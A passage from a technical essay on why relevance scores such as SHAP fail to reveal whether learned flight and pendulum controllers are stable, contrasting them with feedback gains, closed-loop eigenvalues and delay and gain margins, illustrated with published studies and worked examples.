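On the recorded states, this law gave the same elevator angles as the network with its weights frozen. Van Zijl then replaced the learning controller with linear laws of this kind and flew the same mission again. The flight was stable and similar to the original.

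This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement among scoring methods, because a badly wrong control law would have flown the aircraft differently. The experiment shows that the scores captured a working controller, but because the networks had already completed the mission safely, it doesn't show whether the scores would have exposed a dangerous one.

### The same controller near the stall

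A linear law is less surprising in gentle flight, where the aircraft responds almost linearly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) therefore tested the same type of controller in harder conditions. In two tasks, the aircraft had to pitch up and down at 56 to 58 metres a second, just above the speed of about 55 at which its wings stall and lose lift. In a third, it had to roll from side to side with its nose pointed 13 degrees to one side of the oncoming air. The SHAP plots were nearly straight in all three tasks, even though the aircraft stalled and recovered several times in one of them.

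They then rebuilt the controller from the slopes and compared its commands with the recorded ones. The two agreed closely in the rolling task but not in the pitching tasks. For the faster pitching motion, the rebuilt controller's commands had roughly the right shape but the wrong values most of the time. For the slower one, they lacked a frequency component of the elevator's movement.

The cause was a change in the weights, which was less than 8 percent of the largest weight but enough to alter the law. When the researchers cut the data into shorter segments, the rebuilt laws fitted much better and the slopes differed from one segment to the next. The controller was adjusting a linear law as it flew, much as a gain-scheduled autopilot switches between linear controllers as flight conditions change. The plots bent slightly only during the stall recoveries. The straight lines from the long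 stretches had therefore been misleading, and nothing in the plots showed this.

The closed loop also failed twice in the study. In the last 25 seconds of the faster pitching task, the controller diverged and the elevator began to chatter. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen left this period out of the SHAP analysis, which needs nearly constant weights. In another run, they commanded a sideslip of 14 degrees instead of 13. Holding that angle takes 21.89 degrees of rudder, but the rudder's limit is 21.77. The sideslip error oscillated for the whole run while the network commanded more and more rudder. They went back to 13 degrees and did not compute scores for the 14-degree run either.

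Nobody therefore knows whether the slopes would have changed in a way that signaled the divergence before it happened. An engineer could have predicted the rudder failure without such an analysis by comparing the required deflection with the limit, but this comparison uses the aircraft's aerodynamics, which a relevance score doesn't contain.

### When the slope of a SHAP plot is a feedback gain

The slope of a SHAP plot has the same units as a feedback gain, the command's response to a small change in one measurement. The two are equal if the contributions of the inputs simply add up:

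command = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In that case, the SHAP value of input i is

fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the background data

The average is a constant, so the slope of the plot is the derivative of fᵢ, which is also the derivative of the command with respect to xᵢ. For a linear policy, this derivative is the input's weight. Differentiating the network gives the same number with less work, but the plot also shows whether that number stays the same over a range of states.

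If the inputs interact, the slope is an average that may not match the gain anywhere. Take the pendulum with a rate of 0.6 and, as the only background state, the upright rod at rest. Increase the angle from 0.3 to 0.4. SHAP averages two comparisons:

- With the rate at its background value of zero, the command goes from −0.6 to −0.8.
- With the rate at its actual value of 0.6, the command stays at −1 because the motor has already reached its limit.

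The SHAP value of the angle therefore goes from −0.5 to −0.6, a slope of −1. The actual gain is zero in this state and −2 near upright, so an engineer who read the gain off the plot as −1 would be wrong in both places. Such interactions usually show up as scatter, because points with the same angle but different rates have different SHAP values. A thin, straight line suggests that interactions are small within the recorded range.

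A second difficulty arises when the same measurement enters the network twice. In van Zijl's law, the pitch rate appears by itself and again inside the pitch-rate error. Suppose the two slopes were −0.3 and +0.8. The law can then be written in two ways:

−0.3 × pitch rate + 0.8 × (pitch rate − desired rate) = 0.5 × pitch rate − 0.8 × desired rate

The overall gain on the pitch rate is +0.5, although the slope in its own plot is −0.3. Van Zijl found a negative slope for the pitch rate, which by itself would make the elevator reinforce the motion, and noted that the steeper slope of the error makes the overall response stabilising. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen plotted the actual and desired rates separately and found a positive slope for the actual rate and a negative one for the desired rate. The two results fit the same kind of law with its terms grouped differently, although their signs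 seem to conflict.

Relevance scores can also mislead when an input never changes. An input that always equals its background average gets a SHAP value of zero, whatever its weight. In the rolling task, the desired sideslip was always 13 degrees, and its SHAP value was always zero. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen took this as a sign that the controller had learned to ignore the desired value, but the score would have been zero either way. A fixed feature point in Kim and Choi's images could instead get a high score, because their methods compare it with zero. We can't tell from either score what would happen if the constant changed.

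Both Delft studies dropped the constant term because a network without biases outputs zero when all its inputs are zero. This is valid only if the straight line continues to the zero state. The plots couldn't confirm this near the stall, where the recorded angles of attack in the slower task ran from about 7 to 10 degrees.

### The case for relevance scores

The best argument for relevance scores is that they need no model of the plant, so they can be used where the equations of motion are unknown or hard to write down. In its general form, SHAP only requires running the network on chosen inputs, so it works with any architecture. To analyse the closed loop of Kim and Choi's peg-inserting arm, an engineer would need a model of how the peg touches the hole and of how the camera image changes as the arm moves, while the relevance scores needed only the network and the recorded inputs.

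Relevance scores also let engineers check whether a policy's responses make physical sense. When an aircraft yaws to the right, its left wing moves faster and gains lift, which tends to roll the aircraft. Van Zijl found that the ailerons responded to the yaw rate in the direction that counters this roll. A response in the opposite direction would have been a reason to look more closely at the policy.

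In another flight, van Zijl simulated a fault by multiplying every aileron command by 0.25 from the 67th second onwards. The controller took about 50 seconds to follow the desired roll rate again. As expected, its aileron slopes became steeper. The rudder slopes also became steeper, although the rudder had no fault, and the sideslip peaked at about 0.5 degrees instead of 0.1. Van Zijl suspects that the change spread to the rudder through the hidden units that the two outputs share, and suggests giving each output its own network. The flight record alone would have shown the larger sideslip but not this likely cause. The slopes therefore helped to diagnose the problem, but only after the aircraft had begun to fly worse.

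In *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control*, Yue, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fly a tailless aircraft, giving them past states as extra inputs to compensate for slow actuators. They used SHAP to explain how the networks compensate and where their robustness comes from. The evidence for this robustness came from simulations with severe turbulence and altered aircraft parameters.

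Physical plausibility is a loose standard, though, because a knowledgeable person can often find a reason for either sign of a slope. Remman and colleagues relied on intuition when they preferred the causal ranking for their lever-pushing arm. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen described the response to the desired pitch rate as apparently unstable, then suggested why the controller might have learned it. But the desired rate in their tasks was a fixed sine wave that did not depend on the aircraft's motion, so with the controller's weights fixed, no response to it could make the loop unstable. Whether the other slopes are stabilising depends on all of them together and on how the aircraft reacts.

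The SHAP analysis came closest to predicting a failure in the rolling task. The rudder's SHAP slope for the yaw rate had a sign that would make yawing grow, the reward did not include the yaw rate, and the recorded yaw rate was slowly increasing. The paper warned that this could eventually cause problems in flights with sideslip. The warning was based on the slope, knowledge of what a rudder does, and the recorded trend. A longer flight would have tested it, but the reported one ended after 500 seconds.

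## Feedback gains: placing the network's derivative in the loop

The rudder slope that worried de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen acts to increase yawing, but an aircraft also resists yawing on its own, and this resistance may outweigh the rudder's effect. Control engineers use a standard calculation to determine whether small deviations from an equilibrium die away. It combines the network's derivative with two derivatives of the plant.

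### The closed-loop matrix

Let x be the state, u the command, π the policy and f the function that describes how the plant moves:

rate of change of x = f(x, u), where u = π(x)

Linearization replaces both functions with straight-line approximations near the equilibrium:

1. At the equilibrium, f is zero.
2. A small deviation d changes the command by about ∂π/∂x × d.
3. The deviation then changes at a rate of about ∂f/∂x × d + ∂f/∂u × (change in command).
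4. Inserting step 2 into step 3 gives: rate of change of d ≈ (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u × ∂π/∂x) × d.

The expression in brackets is the closed-loop matrix. Its first term, the plant's derivative, describes how the plant would respond to a small push if the command stayed fixed. The rest, the plant's response to commands times the network's derivative, is the effect of feedback. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou, 2018) splits the matrix in the same way and computes the network's part by automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software already uses for training.

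The network's derivative ∂π/∂x is the matrix of feedback gains. It is also gradient saliency, evaluated at the equilibrium with the signs kept. The pendulum's gains are therefore −2 for the angle and −1 for the rate. (Control textbooks usually put the minus sign outside and call them 2 and 1.) With the angle first, the rate second and a semicolon between rows, the pendulum's matrix is

[0, 1; 1, 0] + [0; 1] × [−2, −1] = [0, 1; −1, −1]

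The top row means that the angle changes at the angular rate. The bottom row gives the acceleration, which is now −angle − rate.

### Decay, growth and oscillation

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. A deviation in that direction changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it evolves as e^(λt). To find the pendulum's eigenvalues, insert angle = e^(λt) into acceleration = −angle − rate:

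λ² + λ + 1 = 0, so λ = −0.5 ± 0.87i

The imaginary part means the rod swings at 0.87 radians per time unit, or one full swing in 7.3 units. The real part means the swings shrink as e^(−0.5t), to a tenth of their size in 4.6 units. For a one-metre rod, these times are 2.3 and 1.5 seconds. The deviation shrinks to 16 percent over half a swing, or 3.6 units, which is why the rod released at 0.4 swung about 0.07 past upright.

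Small deviations die away if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. If none is positive but at least one is exactly zero, stability depends on the terms that linearization ignores. When engineers describe the loop in discrete steps, the matrix maps each deviation to the next one, and small deviations die away if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1.

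### The same scores on different plants

The table varies the pendulum's policy and its plant. The gradient's magnitude is 2 for the angle and 1 for the rate in all four rows.

| Command | Angle acceleration | Eigenvalues | Small deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 × angle − rate | angle + command | −0.5 ± 0.87i | Die away |
| −2 × angle + rate | angle + command | 0.5 ± 0.87i | Grow while oscillating |
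| −2 × angle − rate | 3 × angle + command | 0.62, −1.62 | Grow without oscillating |
| −2 × angle + rate | angle − 2 × rate + command | −0.5 ± 0.87i | Die away |

In the second row, the motor pushes with the motion instead of braking it, and each swing to the other side is about six times as large as the last until the command reaches its limit. A heatmap that shows only the size of the gradient, as many image heatmaps do, would look the same for this policy as for the original.

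Keeping the signs does not help in the third row, because the policy is the original one and only the plant has changed. The new plant could be a rod a third as long with a weight nine times as heavy. It is just as hard to turn, but gravity tips it with three times the torque. At a lean of 0.1, gravity contributes an acceleration of 0.3 and the motor pushes back with only 0.2, so the rod falls.

The last row resembles the aircraft's yaw. The rate gain has the wrong sign, but friction at the pivot brakes the rod twice as strongly as the motor drives it, and the closed loop is identical to the original.

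These cases support a general argument:

1. A relevance score of the kinds described so far depends only on the network and on inputs that the user supplies: a state, and perhaps a baseline or background data.
2. Whether small deviations die away also depends on the plant, through ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂u.
3. The policy −2 × angle − rate is stable on one plant and unstable on another, while its scores for the same inputs are identical.
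4. No rule that uses only these scores can therefore classify both loops correctly.

Suppose the plant is acceleration = a × angle + command, and the policy's gains are −k₁ for the angle and −k₂ for the rate. The eigenvalues then satisfy λ² + k₂λ + (k₁ − a) = 0, and both have negative real parts exactly when k₂ is positive and k₁ is greater than a. An engineer who knows a therefore needs only the signed gradient from the network to check these conditions. Van Zijl made a similar informal check of the sign of the aileron response.

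Zhang and Capel (2020), in *LEOC*, tested trained policies on altered plants, keeping each policy fixed while changing masses or gravity to between 50 and 500 percent of the training value. The three tasks included a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Policies with gains from a classical design mostly kept the best possible reward, while ordinarily trained ones did worse. Each policy's gradient at a fixed state would have been the same in every test. Zhang and Capel used reward as a stand-in for stability, so the results don't show exactly where each loop became unstable.

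### Shapley values that include the environment

The first premise can be challenged, because engineers usually record SHAP's background data from the running loop. The plant then influences the scores through the states in the recording. For a linear policy with inputs filled in separately, the plant affects only the averages that SHAP subtracts, so the slopes are the same whichever plant produced the data. A recording made before the weight was replaced also does not reflect the new weight.

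Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, bring the environment in more deliberately. They distinguish three things that Shapley values can divide among the inputs:

- Behaviour is the action itself, or the average command if the policy adds random noise. When some inputs are unknown, the method averages the policy's output over the states that the policy visits and that match the known inputs.
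- The outcome is the expected return. To hide some inputs, the method lets the policy use the average just described whenever it is in the state under study, and act normally everywhere else.
- A prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the agent or by an observer.

In one of their examples, a car follows road signs at two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction, direction and distance each get a behaviour score of 0.25, because either one is enough to identify the junction and therefore the turn. The distance would get this credit even if the network ignored it. Both outcome scores there are zero, because turning left would have reached the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return is 9 with both inputs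 and 4 with neither, so each input gets an outcome score of 2.5.

Behaviour scores thus depend on the plant, which helps determine the states that occur together, but they may still not reflect what matters for stability. Suppose small random pushes keep the pendulum swaying near upright. In the long run, the angle and the rate are uncorrelated, because otherwise the mean squared angle would keep growing or shrinking. If the pushes are Gaussian white noise, the angle and rate are also independent, and each score is the gain times the input's value. At (0.3, 0.1) the scores are −0.6 and −0.1. They stay the same if the coefficient of gravity rises from 1 to 1.9, although deviations then take about 20 time units instead of 4.6 to shrink to a tenth. With a coefficient of 3 the rod falls, and there is no steady state to average over unless each run ends after a set time.

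Outcome scores are an exception to the first premise, so the argument from two plants does not apply to them. However, they explain the return, which can hide drift and oscillation, as Song and colleagues found. Dividing the return among the inputs can't recover what it leaves out. Outcome scores also measure only the effect of knowing an input in a single state. A trajectory through a continuous state space rarely visits the same state twice, so hiding an input in one state would typically change only one command, and the controller issues fifty per second. If the rod falls with or without that change, the scores are probably close to zero. Beechey and colleagues leave detailed treatment of outcomes in continuous control to future work.

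Prediction scores can be zero even in a precarious state. Beechey and colleagues consider a game of Tic-Tac-Toe in which both sides play perfectly and the opponent threatens to complete a line. Every position leads to a draw, so the predicted return is always the same and every square gets a prediction score of zero. But the outcome scores give the most credit to the opponent's two threatening squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block the line.

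Exact outcome scores also take a lot of computation, because each state and each subset of the inputs requires an estimate of the return of a slightly different policy. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the work by training one network to estimate all these returns. This method needs data from the policy acting in its environment, and an engineer who has such data can usually also nudge the machine and watch whether it settles.

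### What the eigenvalues of trained networks show

Izzo and colleagues calculated eigenvalues for 27 networks that steer a simulated quadcopter in a vertical plane. The networks had one to nine hidden layers and learned by imitating 200,000 optimal flights to a hovering position. All 27 were stable near hover, but their equilibria were slightly off target, leaving a steady error of between 0.001 and 0.01.

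The networks' accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide to how fast they settled. Five of them had the same average command error, 0.0059, but the time for the slowest deviation to shrink to a tenth of its initial size ranged from 1.18 to 2.33 seconds. Izzo and colleagues point out that the error measures performance over the whole range of flight, whereas the eigenvalues describe behaviour near one point.

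Accurate networks can be unstable. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, trained networks to stabilise a simulated flow-like process with 64 state variables, repeating the training ten times for each size of training set. Standard networks needed high accuracy, and therefore a large training set, before their eigenvalues all had negative real parts. In 100 simulations started at the edge of the training region, only the most accurate standard networks brought the process back every time. In a test with a simulated drone, one network followed the optimal flight closely, then suddenly lost stability and settled in the wrong state.

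An accurate network can fail this way because a small error in the command can have a steep slope. Add a ripple to the pendulum's policy:

command = −2 × angle − rate + 0.01 × sin(200 × angle)

The command is never off by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope at upright is +2, which cancels the angle gain. One eigenvalue becomes 0.62, so the upright position is unstable. The rod drifts to a lean of about 0.0095 radians, roughly half a degree, and stays there instead of falling over. A positive eigenvalue shows that the machine will leave the equilibrium, but not how far it will go.

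Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, report the same kind of behaviour in policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which tend to reach the neighbourhood of the target and then keep oscillating around it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a network close enough to the optimal policy stays within a small distance of the target. To make it settle exactly, they also control its derivative:

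1. During training, they record what the plant does near the target, first with no command and then with commands.
2. They fit the plant's derivatives to these records.
3. From the fitted derivatives they calculate the gains of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands.
4. They add a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the network's derivative and these gains.

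In their simulations, only the policies trained this way settled at the target. The printed penalty compares the derivative with K, but the regulator's command is −Kx, so the derivative should match −K. Their appendix also uses the condition on real parts, although the system moves in discrete steps and therefore needs the condition on magnitudes.

The first two steps weaken one argument for relevance scores, which is that they need no model of the plant. Checking local stability requires only the plant's derivatives at one state, not its full equations of motion. Engineers can estimate those derivatives from measurements, but they need a safe way to collect the measurements near an equilibrium that may be unstable.

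Other designs build the gains into the network. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues replace the network's own linear part at the target with the LQR command, so the total derivative there equals the LQR gain whatever the weights are. Zhang and Capel blend a linear controller with a trained one, giving the linear one full control at the target. On the pendulum, their ordinarily trained policy settled an average of 1.8 degrees off target after a push, while the blended one settled almost exactly on target. These guarantees hold for the plant whose derivatives the designer used to calculate the gains.

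Eigenvalues can also change during training before the reward does. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) fitted a linear model, next state = A × state + B × action, to recordings of agents learning to balance a pole on a cart. With one training algorithm, the reward hardly changed for the first 1,000 rounds, but the largest eigenvalue of A was already falling towards the end of that period. The reward then began to rise and had improved greatly by round 1,600.

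The eigenvalue was an early sign of improvement, not of failure. It was also not an eigenvalue of the closed loop, because the model puts the effect of the actions in a separate term. The plant never changed, so A probably changed because the agents visited different states as they learned. In another task, swinging a two-link arm above a line, the largest eigenvalue was also smaller for better agents. Redman interprets the decrease there as less stable motion, which the task requires. The eigenvalue is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task.

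### Where linearization fails

The eigenvalues at an equilibrium describe only deviations small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold. The pendulum's upright eigenvalues are the same whether it starts at 0.1 or at 1.1, but it falls if it starts at 1.1. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) notes that the loop's equilibrium generally differs from the target, so the engineer must first search numerically for states where f is zero, then linearize there. One such state is the pendulum's leaning equilibrium at 1, where saturation makes the network's derivative zero. This leaves only the plant's own derivative, with eigenvalues of 1 and −1.

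Checking the eigenvalues at every state doesn't always show whether a system recovers from large deviations. *The hybrid matching of Hurwitz systems* (Mello and Santana, 2025) recounts the history of the Markus–Yamabe conjecture, which holds that if a smooth system has a single equilibrium and every eigenvalue at every state has a negative real part, then all trajectories settle at that equilibrium. Mathematicians proved it for two state variables and found counterexamples for three or more. Nor does a positive eigenvalue at one state mean that the system won't recover from there. When the pendulum is at rest at 0.6, the command is at its limit and the local eigenvalues are again 1 and −1, but the rod returns to upright.

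Networks with rectified linear units have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and the derivative is undefined. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) proves that when such a network controls a linear plant, the closed loop follows a separate linear law, plus a constant, in each region between kinks. A kink at the equilibrium can make the computed gains wrong, because most deep-learning programs set the slope of a rectified linear unit to 0 when its input is 0. For the pendulum's two-unit network at upright, they would compute both gains as 0, and the stable loop would appear unstable. Izzo and colleagues avoided the problem by using a smooth version of the unit.

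With two state variables, calculating the eigenvalues on each side of the kink is enough to establish stability. Mello and Santana cite a proof that two stable linear systems, joined without a jump along a straight line through the equilibrium, always form a stable system. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* (Carmona, Freire and colleagues) and *The continuous matching of two stable linear systems can be unstable* (Freire Macías, Ponce and colleagues, 2007) report that with three state variables the combined system can be unstable. A pendulum whose motor takes time to build up torque has three state variables. Biases usually move the kinks slightly away from the equilibrium, so the derivative exists at the equilibrium, but the linear approximation may hold only in a tiny region around it.

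Policies with memory need a larger matrix. Suppose the pendulum's policy cannot measure the rate and instead stores a number m that follows the angle with a lag:

rate of change of m = 5 × (angle − m)

command = −7 × angle + 5 × m

The difference between the angle and m estimates the rate, so the policy behaves much like the original. But the derivative with respect to the measured angle, with m held fixed, is −7, and no input provides damping. A matrix built from this number alone has eigenvalues of ±2.4i, which would mean the rod swings forever. Including m as a third state variable gives eigenvalues of −3.8 and −0.6 ± 1.0i, so the swings die away. If a network has hundreds of memory units, the matrix should include all of them.

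Some tasks have no equilibrium. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) trains animated characters and legged robots with a penalty on the size of the network's derivative, which makes their movements smoother. When a character imitates a recorded motion, the policy is a linear feedback law whose gains change over time. Such a loop can be unstable even if its eigenvalues have negative real parts at every moment, because deviations can still grow briefly in some directions, and those directions change over time.

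The eigenvalues are also only as accurate as the plant's derivatives. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) studies controllers designed on a linear model and splits the real loop's matrix into the model's prediction and an error. If the error is below a threshold that depends on the predicted matrix, the predicted eigenvalues correctly show whether the real loop is stable. For the pendulum with gains of −2 and −1, a model with a gravity coefficient of 1 correctly predicts that the loop is stable as long as the true coefficient is below 2.

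## Stability margins: how much delay and model error a controller tolerates

The limit of 2 on the pendulum's true gravity coefficient is an example of a stability margin, the amount by which one property of a closed loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. Eigenvalues settle the question of stability for a single model, but no machine matches its model exactly. Its motors are somewhat stronger or weaker than assumed, and its commands take effect late. Control engineers use three margins to describe how much of this a controller tolerates:

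- The gain margin is the range of factors that could multiply every command without making the loop unstable. A motor that delivers only 80 percent of the commanded torque corresponds to a factor of 0.8. Engineers often express a factor in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(factor), so a doubling is 6 dB.
- The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop tolerates in an oscillation at one particular frequency.
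- The delay margin is the longest delay that the loop tolerates.

### Computing the margins

All three come from a thought experiment. Cut the loop where the command enters the plant, send in a small sine wave of frequency ω, and look at the command that the policy returns. If it has the same size as the one sent in and is in step with it, the oscillation would sustain itself once the loop was closed again. For the pendulum, the calculation runs as follows:

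1. A command of amplitude 1 makes the rod swing with amplitude 1/(1 + ω²), in the direction opposite to the command.
2. The policy responds with 2 times the angle and 1 times the rate. The rate is ω times as large as the angle and a quarter of a cycle ahead of it, so together they amount to √(4 + ω²) times the swing.
3. The returned command therefore has amplitude √(4 + ω²)/(1 + ω²) and leads the original by arctan(ω/2).
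4. The amplitude is 1 at ω = 1.14, which engineers call the crossover frequency. The lead there is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians. This is the phase margin.
5. A delay of τ makes the returned command lag by ω × τ. It uses up the lead when τ = 0.52/1.14 = 0.45 time units, which is the delay margin.

The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the delay margin is the shortest of the resulting delays. For a one-metre rod, 0.45 time units is about 0.15 seconds, or seven steps of a policy that runs 50 times a second. Holding each command until the next step already acts like a delay of about half a step.

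The gain margin follows from the earlier conditions on the eigenvalues. If a factor k multiplies the pendulum's command, the angle gain becomes 2k, which must exceed 1 to overcome gravity. The rod therefore falls if the motor delivers less than half the commanded torque. This model has no upper limit on k without delay, but a delay of 0.2 time units introduces a limit of 6.2. Each margin therefore holds only if the rest of the model is correct.

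### Ten times the gain

Suppose an engineer multiplies both of the pendulum's gains by ten:

command = −(20 × angle + 10 × angular rate), again limited to between −1 and 1

At an angle of 0.03 and a rate of 0.01, the original policy's command is −0.07 and the new policy's is −0.7. Gradient times input attributes −0.06 to the angle and −0.01 to the rate for the original policy, and −0.6 and −0.1 for the new one, so the angle's share is 86 percent in both. Integrated gradients, LRP and SHAP also each give the angle the same share for both policies, provided that the baseline or background data are the same and no command reaches its limit.

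| | Original gains | Tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the command, angle and rate | 86%, 14% | 86%, 14% |
| Smallest tolerable gain factor | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Crossover frequency | 1.14 | 10.1 |
| Phase margin | 30° | 79° |
| Delay margin, in time units | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Delay margin for a one-metre rod | 0.15 s | 0.04 s |

The tenfold policy has better gain and phase margins but tolerates less than a third as much delay. Its crossover frequency is nine times as high, so a given delay causes nine times as much phase lag there.

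With a delay of 0.2 time units, or 0.06 seconds for the one-metre rod, the original policy still brings the rod to rest, but the swings take 6.6 time units to shrink to a tenth of their size instead of 4.6. Under the tenfold policy, small swings grow until the command reaches its maximum, and the rod then keeps shaking by about 0.03 radians to either side. Halving the tenfold policy's output would stop the shaking, because five times the original gain is below the stability limit of 6.2 times.

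The unscaled gradient does differ between the policies. It is −2 and −1 for one, and −20 and −10 for the tenfold policy, so an engineer who kept the unscaled values would notice that the tenfold policy reacts more strongly. But whether a gain of −20 is too strong depends on the plant and the delay, and the network contains neither. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on fitting large pretrained models to a given robot, likewise calls performance under delay "a property of the loop".

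That paper also distinguishes two ways for the robot to act during the delay. If it holds an old command, the error grows as though there were no feedback. The network can instead send a plan, such as a series of target positions, which a fast inner controller follows using fresh measurements, and this limits the error. The delay a network can tolerate therefore depends on how the robot uses the network's outputs.

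For comparison, the linear-quadratic regulator, which supplied the gains for the designs described earlier, tolerates any gain factor above one half and a lag of up to 60 degrees. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on this guarantee for an aircraft controller. The guarantee applies where the commands enter the plant. At the yaw-rate measurement, the aircraft controller tolerates a gain factor of at most 32 dB, or about 40, because an added estimator of outside disturbances uses that measurement.

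The pendulum's original policy has a phase margin of 30 degrees, which is below the guaranteed margin used as the benchmark, while the tenfold policy meets it. The guaranteed phase margin allows less delay, in seconds, as the crossover frequency rises.

### Testing for margins

A trained network is nonlinear, so the sine-wave thought experiment applies only to its linear approximation near an equilibrium. Engineers can also find margins by simulating the full loop and degrading it until it fails. Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019) did this for an air vehicle steered by tail fins in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*. Their network sets the four gains of a standard autopilot according to angle of attack, speed and height, rather than commanding the fins directly.

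To find the gain margin, they inserted a factor in front of the fin actuator and raised it until the loop became unstable. For the phase margin, they inserted a delay there, raised it in the same way, and read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation from the simulation:

phase margin in degrees = 360 × f × longest tolerable delay

At heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, the autopilot met the usual design criteria of a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45 degrees. But the test raised the gain and never lowered it, so the 6 dB figure does not cover a weak actuator. The vehicle, like the pendulum, is unstable without control, so too small a gain could also make it diverge.

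Such tests are uncommon in research on learned controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) lists eight earlier studies and the measures of quality they used. These include tracking error, settling time, cost, return and success rate, but no stability margin. The paper also compares four learning algorithms with a linear optimal controller, using gain and delay margins among its measures.

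*CORE-RL* (2026) tests delay tolerance statistically. It runs a trained policy for 10,000 episodes at each of several delays, from zero to five steps, and computes an upper bound on the failure rate. The policy passes if the bound is at most 5 percent. One policy for a simulated car failed the test at zero delay, exceeding its safety budget in 19.5 percent of episodes.

Testing a policy with added delay needs no equations and covers large deviations and saturated commands, which a linear margin leaves out. But the results apply only to the delays and starting states tested. A policy that passes with two steps of delay might become unstable with three, whereas a delay margin tells us how much added delay the controller can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

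### Twenty-seven quadcopter networks

Izzo and colleagues computed the delay margin for each of their 27 quadcopter networks, all of which were stable near hover without delay. They assumed that the networks received the state from a time τ earlier. This delay multiplies the feedback part of the closed-loop matrix by e^(−λτ), so the eigenvalues λ must satisfy

determinant of (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u × ∂π/∂x × e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

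where I is the identity matrix. Because λ also appears in the exponent, the equation has infinitely many solutions, and ordinary eigenvalue software cannot solve it. Izzo and colleagues first replaced the delay with an approximation, a ratio of two polynomials, which turns the problem into an ordinary matrix with some extra state variables. They used its eigenvalues as starting guesses for the exact equation. Then they raised τ until the real part of one solution reached zero.

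The delay margins ranged from 0.022 to 0.140 seconds. At 50 steps a second, the network with the smallest margin could tolerate a delay of about one step. Twelve of the 27 networks would lose stability with a delay of 0.04 seconds, the latency that *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* measured between the cameras and the commands of a real robot arm.

The three networks with a single hidden layer were the least accurate but tolerated the most delay. Their command errors were around 0.03, and their delay margins were between 0.134 and 0.140 seconds. The other networks had errors of 0.011 or less and delay margins of no more than 0.091 seconds. Izzo and colleagues describe this as a choice between closeness to the optimum and robustness to delay.

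The trade-off between accuracy and delay margin disappears among the deeper networks. The five networks with an error of 0.0059 had delay margins between 0.043 and 0.071 seconds. Two others had nearly equal errors, 0.0072 and 0.0074, but their margins were 0.022 and 0.091 seconds. The networks with two or three hidden layers all had margins below 0.035 seconds, although some were more accurate than deeper networks with larger margins. Izzo and colleagues found no clear relation between network architecture and decay time or period of oscillation, the other linear measures.

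The study reports one trained network for each architecture, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the spread. Even so, accuracy on held-out data was almost useless for predicting how much delay these networks tolerate.

### A drone that oscillated only in the air

Bøhn and colleagues' fixed-wing drone at first oscillated in the air but not in simulation, because the real control loop had no stability margin left. For the same inputs, the network's relevance scores would be the same in both settings, since only the plant and the delay differed. Halving the outputs kept the drone flying, much as halving the tenfold policy's output would steady the pendulum.

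The later simulation that reproduced the oscillation with a longer delay in effect tested the delay margin. If the researchers had run it before the flight, they would have learned that the policy was sensitive to delay. They might still have flown, because they estimated the real delay at 10 milliseconds, the value used in training. And if the simulator overstated the pitch damping, as they first suspected, a margin calculated from it would have been too optimistic.

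Bøhn and colleagues attribute the success of training with a 100-millisecond delay to larger phase margins. This is plausible, but they do not report a phase margin for any policy. The final policy also had other safeguards. Its training varied the simulated aircraft between episodes and penalised large outputs and large differences between commands in successive or similar states. At each step, the network received the last ten sets of 14 measurements.

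The design of the first layer also affected the gains. In the final design, this layer slides small filters along the ten time steps. A version with a fully connected first layer earned about as much reward, but its gains for the roll and pitch errors were considerably higher and it oscillated more.

The final policy flew over two days in September 2021. On the second day the wind averaged 12.5 metres a second, about 70 percent of the drone's cruising speed. The researchers compared the policy with ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot whose commands depend on the error, its accumulated sum and the rate of rotation. The two responded similarly to new roll and pitch targets. Between their flights, the drone suffered structural damage while the policy was not controlling it, so the policy flew it with a new wing and duct tape. The repairs count as a test of robustness but make the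 comparison less exact.

### The learned gains beside those of an autopilot

Bøhn and colleagues set all the policy's inputs to their values in level flight, varied one input at a time, and measured the slope of the response. The table shows these slopes beside ArduPlane's gains. The roll rows give the aileron response, and the pitch rows give the elevator response.

| Input | Learned policy | ArduPlane |
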